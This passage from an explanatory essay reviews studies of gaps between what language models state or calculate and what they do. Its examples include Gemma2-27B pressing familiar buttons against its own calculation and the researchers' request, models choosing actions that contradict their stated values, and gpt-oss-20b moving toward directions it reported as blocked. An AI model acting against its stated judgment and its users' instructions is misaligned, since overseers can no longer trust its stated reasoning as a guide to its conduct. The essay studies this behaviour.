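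The paper defines a greedy choice as the button with the highest value among those already pressed. If the model has already pressed the best button, the greedy choice and the best choice are the same, so every greedy mistake must have happened when the best button was still untried. The failure is large but limited to these cases, in which the model calculated that it should try a new button and then pressed a familiar one. In a separate test that began with the model trying every button, Gemma2-27B came close to the rule's results.

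*Agentic Large Language Models* describes the knowing–doing gap differently, as a failure to execute an algorithm that the model has described correctly, and suggests handing the algorithm to an external interpreter. That explanation doesn't fit this case well, because Gemma usually did the calculation correctly and then chose the wrong button. An interpreter would help only if it also chose the button.

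A more serious doubt is whether the calculation reflects the model's own judgment. The researchers told the model which rule to use, and a model can apply a rule correctly while its training favors another choice, just as a student can work out a textbook answer without believing it. Even so, the researchers also asked the model to act on the values, so its action contradicted both their request and its own written result.

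Habits learned from text could override the calculation. When Schmied and colleagues filled the game's history with repetitions of one button, the smallest model, Gemma2-2B, chose the most frequent button up to 96% of the time, regardless of its reward. The 27B model did so only 14% of the time, but it favored buttons that had given high rewards. Reinforcement learning on the game's rewards weakened such habits in the 2B model and increased the share of buttons it tried by 12 percentage points. A bonus for pressing untried buttons had a larger effect.

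### Stated values and chosen actions

Psychologists often study the gap between what people say they value and what they do. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, looked for this gap in seven language models. They combined 56 values, such as loyalty and social power, with 12 countries and 11 topics, for a total of 7,392 cases. In one set of prompts, a model rated its agreement with a value for a given country and topic. In another, it chose between two descriptions of actions, one expressing the value and one rejecting it. Each result is an average over eight prompt wordings.

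Shen and colleagues report substantial gaps, with F1 scores from 0.179 for GPT-3.5 to 0.564 for GPT-4o-mini. Yet only 14 to 19% of the cases were mismatches. The scores are low because F1 here counts only agreement on rejecting a value, and the models rejected few values. The last three rows of the table are calculations from the published F1 scores and mismatches:

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
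| F1 | 0.179 | 0.564 |
| Mismatches, % | 19.2 | 15.5 |
| Cases where the model says it rejects the value | about 1,540 | about 1,470 |
| Cases where it chooses the action that rejects the value | about 190 | about 1,160 |
| Agreement after correction for chance | 0.14 | 0.47 |

GPT-3.5 almost always chose the action that expressed the value, regardless of its earlier statements about that value. This looks more like a bias toward one kind of description than thousands of separate decisions to act against its values. GPT-4o-mini's choices followed its statements moderately well.

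Some mismatches may not be contradictions. In one example, a model agrees with loyalty in a religious setting but chooses to criticize members of its group when it disagrees with them, instead of giving them "unwavering support". Most people who value loyalty would accept such criticism. In another, a model rejects social power but chooses to delegate tasks and hold a team to its deadlines, which is ordinary management. Human annotators also found that 12% of a sample of actions did not correctly express the intended stance. Moreover, the models only chose between descriptions of actions and did not carry them out. The study shows that a model's general statements are an unreliable guide to its specific choices, but it is weak evidence that those choices went against a settled judgment.

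### Verdicts that come too late

Shen and colleagues obtained the statement and the choice from separate prompts, as most studies of generators and validators do. A verdict elicited later, however, may not have existed while the model was writing. When GPT-4 denied in a new session that 13 is a factor of 9677, it may have been checking the division for the first time. If so, it had no judgment to ignore when it gave its earlier answer. Asking repeatedly, as Reblitz-Richardson did nine times for each moral judgment, filters out chance answers but doesn't show that the judgment existed earlier, because a model could compute the same verdict afresh every time.

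The objection probably applies often. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) gave models acceptable tasks that involved harmful material supplied by the user. Asking for a safety check first sharply reduced harmful responses in every model, to below 5% in several. Telling models to skip the check gave nearly the same results as an ordinary prompt. The paper suggests that models can recognise harmful material but don't always use this ability. If that's right, the models made no judgment during ordinary generation, rather than making one and overriding it. But the request for a check could also have worked as an instruction to be careful, and a model might recognise the material as harmful but see nothing wrong with the task.

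A study can meet the objection by having the model write its judgment before its output, as in the button game. When Gemma2-27B chose a button, its calculation was already part of the text that determined the probabilities of the next tokens.

Another approach is to interrupt the model. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model, move through a small maze where it had to fetch a key, pass a locked door and reach a goal. At many points during its reasoning, they made it choose immediately among the four directions and recorded the probabilities. For 46 decisions, they also asked it factual questions at these points, such as ones about its surroundings.

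The average probability of the move the model eventually made rose from 0.35 early in the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. The preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through. These changes had little to do with corrected facts. Of the 682 changes in preferred move, only 14 came with any of six answers about the current state switching between right and wrong. In 66 of the 161 switches from a best move to a worse one, all six answers were right before and after.

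A model can correctly identify its position and still plan a bad route, so correct facts alone don't amount to a judgment that the move is wrong. Three cases that Okcu and colleagues describe come closer to showing such a judgment, because the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked but moved that way anyway. However, three selected examples can't show how common this is. Interrupting the model to question it also only partly answers the objection, because the question may prompt it to work out a fact it was not using.

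Probes avoid asking anything. Okcu and colleagues used them to estimate the model's beliefs about the state of the maze, and estimated from its moves how much it valued each possible next state. They then calculated how much expected value a move gave up:

R = expected value of the best move − expected value of the chosen move

R averaged 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 when it could reason first. This suggests that reasoning makes the model's moves more consistent with its beliefs, but the evidence is weak because it depends on estimated values that predicted moves poorly. They predicted only 29% of moves without reasoning, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and 45% with it. Values that fit the moves better will tend to make R smaller, whether or not the model has become more consistent. A probe may also read information that has no effect on what the model does.

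The most informative test is to change the judgment and see whether the output changes. Okcu and colleagues combined the maze from one decision with part of the reasoning from another. The model gave the move that fitted this reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the move it had originally made in that maze only 0.13 to 0.17. Adding one sentence asserting that the model's second-choice move was right also switched its preference in most cases. The preference switched every time when the model was still undecided, and in 62.5% of cases when the probability of its eventual move was already at least 0.95. Adding a neutral sentence changed the preference in fewer than 10% of cases.

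Editing the model's internal states had much less effect. The researchers edited them at a place in the network where a probe could read how settled the model's choice was. Pushing the states toward a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random push of the same size. Completely replacing the states of the last 12 reasoning tokens worked in at most 20.8% of cases. These results don't prove that the model ignores what those states contain, because the probe read how settled the choice was, not which move it favored, and the rest of the written reasoning could still influence the result.

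In gpt-oss-20b, a written judgment strongly influences the move, even when the judgment is false, but Gemma2-27B pressed familiar buttons despite its written calculation. Reinforcement learning may explain the difference, since gpt-oss-20b was trained with rewards for reasoning that led to right answers, but the tasks differ too much to be sure. Experiments that relabel a model's errors as someone else's don't settle the matter either, because the model often gives the right verdict only after the relabelling.

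Some people argue that an AI may understand human values without being motivated by them. Gaps between judgment and action support a modest version of this claim, that a model can state the right choice and make another, so good answers to questions about ethics are poor evidence of good conduct. These gaps don't show that the model is pursuing some other value. Gemma2-27B's habit of pressing familiar buttons explains its behavior without any rival goal, and a model that was never prompted to consider whether its task was harmful has not disregarded a judgment. The absence of a gap doesn't show that values motivate a model either, because its statements and actions could both follow from what its training rewarded. To test the stronger claim, researchers would need cases where the model has already written that an action is wrong and no habit or instruction favors that action, yet the model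 still takes it across many settings.
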